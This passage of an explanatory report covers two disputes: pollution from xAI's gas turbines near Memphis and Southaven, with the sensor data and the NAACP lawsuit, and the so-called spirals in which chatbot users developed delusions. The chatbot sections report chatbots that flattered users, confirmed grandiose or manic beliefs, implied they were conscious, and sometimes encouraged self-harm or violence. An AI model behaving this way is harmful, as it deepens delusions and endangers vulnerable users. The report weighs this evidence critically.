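According to the Memphis Flyer, the county health department rejected the comparison with the EPA's limit, arguing that the EPA has not approved these sensors for regulatory use, that they can read too high in cold, damp weather, and that nobody should compare four months of data with a yearly standard. None of the official monitors in the Memphis area had recorded illegal levels in 2026. The researchers replied that they had calibrated the sensors beside official monitors for a month and used the EPA's own correction formula. They also said that the nearest county station was 15 to 20 miles from some of the neighborhoods, and that pollution can vary from block to block.

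The reply about distance is close to the argument of the parents Beck describes, and it is a good one, because clean air 15 miles away is weak evidence about the air in Boxtown. But the department was right about the season. The researchers also reported that levels exceeded 9 micrograms in 62 percent of hours. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a place whose yearly average was exactly 9 would also exceed 9 in a large share of hours, often nearly half. The average of 15 is more informative.

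The sensors could not show where the particles came from. Particle levels in the area had been near or above the limit before xAI arrived, there were no earlier readings from the same sites, and the researchers had not yet analyzed the wind. The project also had partisan funders, including the Sierra Club, which the law center had represented against xAI along with Memphis Community Against Pollution.

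Residents near Meta's data center in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, also lack official data, since the nearest state monitor is more than 30 miles away. Reporters put sensors on homes there in July 2026, and WWNO's *Early data show the air around Meta’s Louisiana data center* (2026) reports air pollution above EPA limits during construction.

### What regulators and courts did

Regulators mostly accepted xAI's position. The county let "temporary" turbines run without permits and in July 2025 approved 15 permanent ones. xAI removed the others after the NAACP threatened to sue, and a county board then dismissed the groups' appeal because there was nothing left to decide. In January 2026 the EPA stated that even portable turbines need permits. But Mississippi's regulator had told xAI that the Southaven turbines were exempt because they stood on trailers, and journalists filmed them running after the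 EPA's statement, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*.

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 over its Colossus 2 turbines. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side and called the data center "a matter of paramount national security", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Judge Debra Brown denied the government's request on 19 October. On 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. The emissions in the complaint, including about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, remain allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She had not yet decided whether to stop the turbines while the case continued.

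The residents' legal success therefore depended on the meaning of "mobile", and they did not have to prove that anyone was ill. The victims Beck describes usually failed because they had to trace an illness to one polluter among many. When the Clean Air Act requires a power plant to have a permit, the requirement applies whether or not the plant has harmed a particular neighbor. This is an exception to Beck's rule that experience does not count without scientific proof, though the permit requirement itself is based on decades of research into air pollution.

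The rulings have changed little in practice. Mississippi's regulator replied that it was not a party to the case and was not bound by the order, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has 69 temporary turbines in Southaven and says it will remove them by July 2027. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal, according to Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026).

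Residents had more direct influence on the city council. Hundreds attended a meeting in October 2026, where some spoke about inhalers and sick relatives. The council paused data center development for 135 days, but a proposal for an 18-month pause failed on a tied vote, according to Mother Jones' *Memphis wants to be the “Digital Delta.” Its residents want to breathe* (2026).

Nobody has shown that the turbines made a particular person ill. Chow describes a Boxtown woman who had her first severe asthma attack in 15 years in the summer of 2025, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the turbines caused it, and a 2013 study had already found the area's cancer risk to be four times the national average. *Southaven Power Plant Emissions 19 Times Permit Level* (Myers, 2026) reports new satellite research that puts nitrogen oxide emissions at Southaven since February 2026 at roughly 19 times the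 level the state permit anticipates. If other researchers confirm this, they will know much more about what the plant emits, but still not how those emissions have affected its neighbors' health.

### People who came to believe their chatbots

In the other dispute, people who suspect a chatbot of harm often still have every word it wrote as evidence. Tom Millar, a former prison officer in Canada, asked ChatGPT about the speed of light in April 2025 and recalls it replying that nobody had ever thought of things this way. He came to believe he had solved the great problems of physics, spent up to 16 hours a day with the chatbot, and applied to be pope. Doctors twice admitted him to a psychiatric ward against his will. He began to doubt his discoveries about a month after his wife left him, and then read a news article about another Canadian with a similar experience, according to AFP's *I applied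 to be pope* (2026).

The Human Line Project grew out of that kind of recognition. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian in his twenties, set up the support group in 2025 for users and their relatives. Members call the experience "spiraling". The press often calls it "AI psychosis", which is not a clinical diagnosis. The group had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026), and later about 400. It vets newcomers because people had joined to mock its members, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*.

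The group also collects cases, which the *Guardian* reported in March 2026 included 15 suicides and 90 hospitalizations. Irish Tech News (2026) repeats these figures. A later BBC investigation, which The Slop News summarizes, put the total at 414 cases in 31 countries. Reporters and researchers have confirmed parts of some accounts, but CNN said it had not independently confirmed the stories relatives told in the group's online chat.

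Users and relatives saw that strangers' conversations had gone wrong in similar ways, a pattern that doctors treating one patient at a time could easily miss. But the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had already suggested in a journal in 2023 that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. The families added a large number of cases and brought public attention to the danger.

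A collection of cases can't show how often chatbots cause delusions, or whether they cause them at all. Suppose one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic illness each year. Then 800 million users would include 160,000 such people even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have talked to a chatbot about their delusions. The 414 cases also come from people who looked for a group that blames chatbots, and members may come to remember their experiences the way the group describes them. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* says there is too little research to tell whether this is a new phenomenon or existing tendencies in a new form. It quotes the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor, who thinks both can be true, because AI can start a delusional spiral but does not create the biological conditions for it.

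Families have also gone to court, including over the deaths of two American teenagers, aged 14 and 16. In November 2025 two legal organizations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. The next month 42 state attorneys general demanded safeguards from chatbot developers. Lawyers on both sides choose evidence that helps their case, so plaintiffs' filings show the worst cases and passages. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that families and researchers could not otherwise obtain.

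### Nineteen users' chat logs

Chancellor also worked on the most detailed study of such conversations, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some logs came through the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details, and others from a survey the researchers had advertised. The team, which included a psychiatrist, drew up 28 categories, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. They used an AI model to label the messages because there were too many to label by hand. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time.

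The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of its messages, and implied that it was conscious or had feelings in 21.2 percent. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. The researchers checked by hand every message the model had flagged as mentioning suicide or violence. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged them or referred them to help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 percent. One of the 19 users died by suicide. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases and discouraged them in a sixth. One passage of the paper gives 17 percent for encouragement, probably by confusing the two figures.

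These logs are better evidence than the members' recollections because they record what both sides wrote at the time. But we can't tell from them whether the chatbot caused the delusions. All 19 users had delusions because the researchers left out logs without signs of them. The researchers also did not compare the logs with those of users who stayed well, whom chatbots may also flatter. Any link between romance and longer conversations could run in either direction.

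In an experiment reported in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, researchers made one of the missing comparisons. They found ChatGPT far more likely to respond inappropriately to psychotic messages than to ordinary ones, according to the Daily Tribune's *Experts raise concern over growing cases of AI-induced delusions* (2026). This makes it more plausible that a chatbot can worsen a delusion, but the experiment can't show how often this happens because it compared messages, not people.

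Clinicians can add medical evidence that chat logs leave out. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes a student in his twenties who developed severe mania over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use while writing his master's thesis. He believed he could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT kept confirming these beliefs. Doctors found no personal or family history of mental illness, no drug use and no physical disease. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The medical evidence rules out several other explanations, but mania often first appears in early adulthood, and nobody can know whether this student would have become ill anyway.

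### What the companies know

Companies have data that the families lack. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates don't establish cause, since a person already in crisis may turn to a chatbot for help, but they show that the Human Line Project's 414 cases can't measure the size of the problem.

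Anthropic and the University of Toronto studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that it rarely distorted a user's sense of reality. They chose their own definitions and used automated methods to search private conversations, which outsiders cannot check. Moore and colleagues warn that such methods can miss euphemisms for suicide.

The companies have also changed their products. In August 2025 OpenAI described measures to direct people in distress to crisis lines and to have staff review threats of physical harm. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, said it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18. These changes suggest public complaints had some effect, though the companies also faced lawsuits and had their own data. Moore and colleagues still found flattery and delusions in conversations with GPT-5, released in August 2025, but had too few of these conversations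 to tell whether it was safer than its predecessor.

They want companies to share anonymized records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases that ended well. These records alone would not establish cause. Companies have the conversations and hospitals have the records of who became ill, so researchers would need both, along with the conversations of similar people who stayed healthy.
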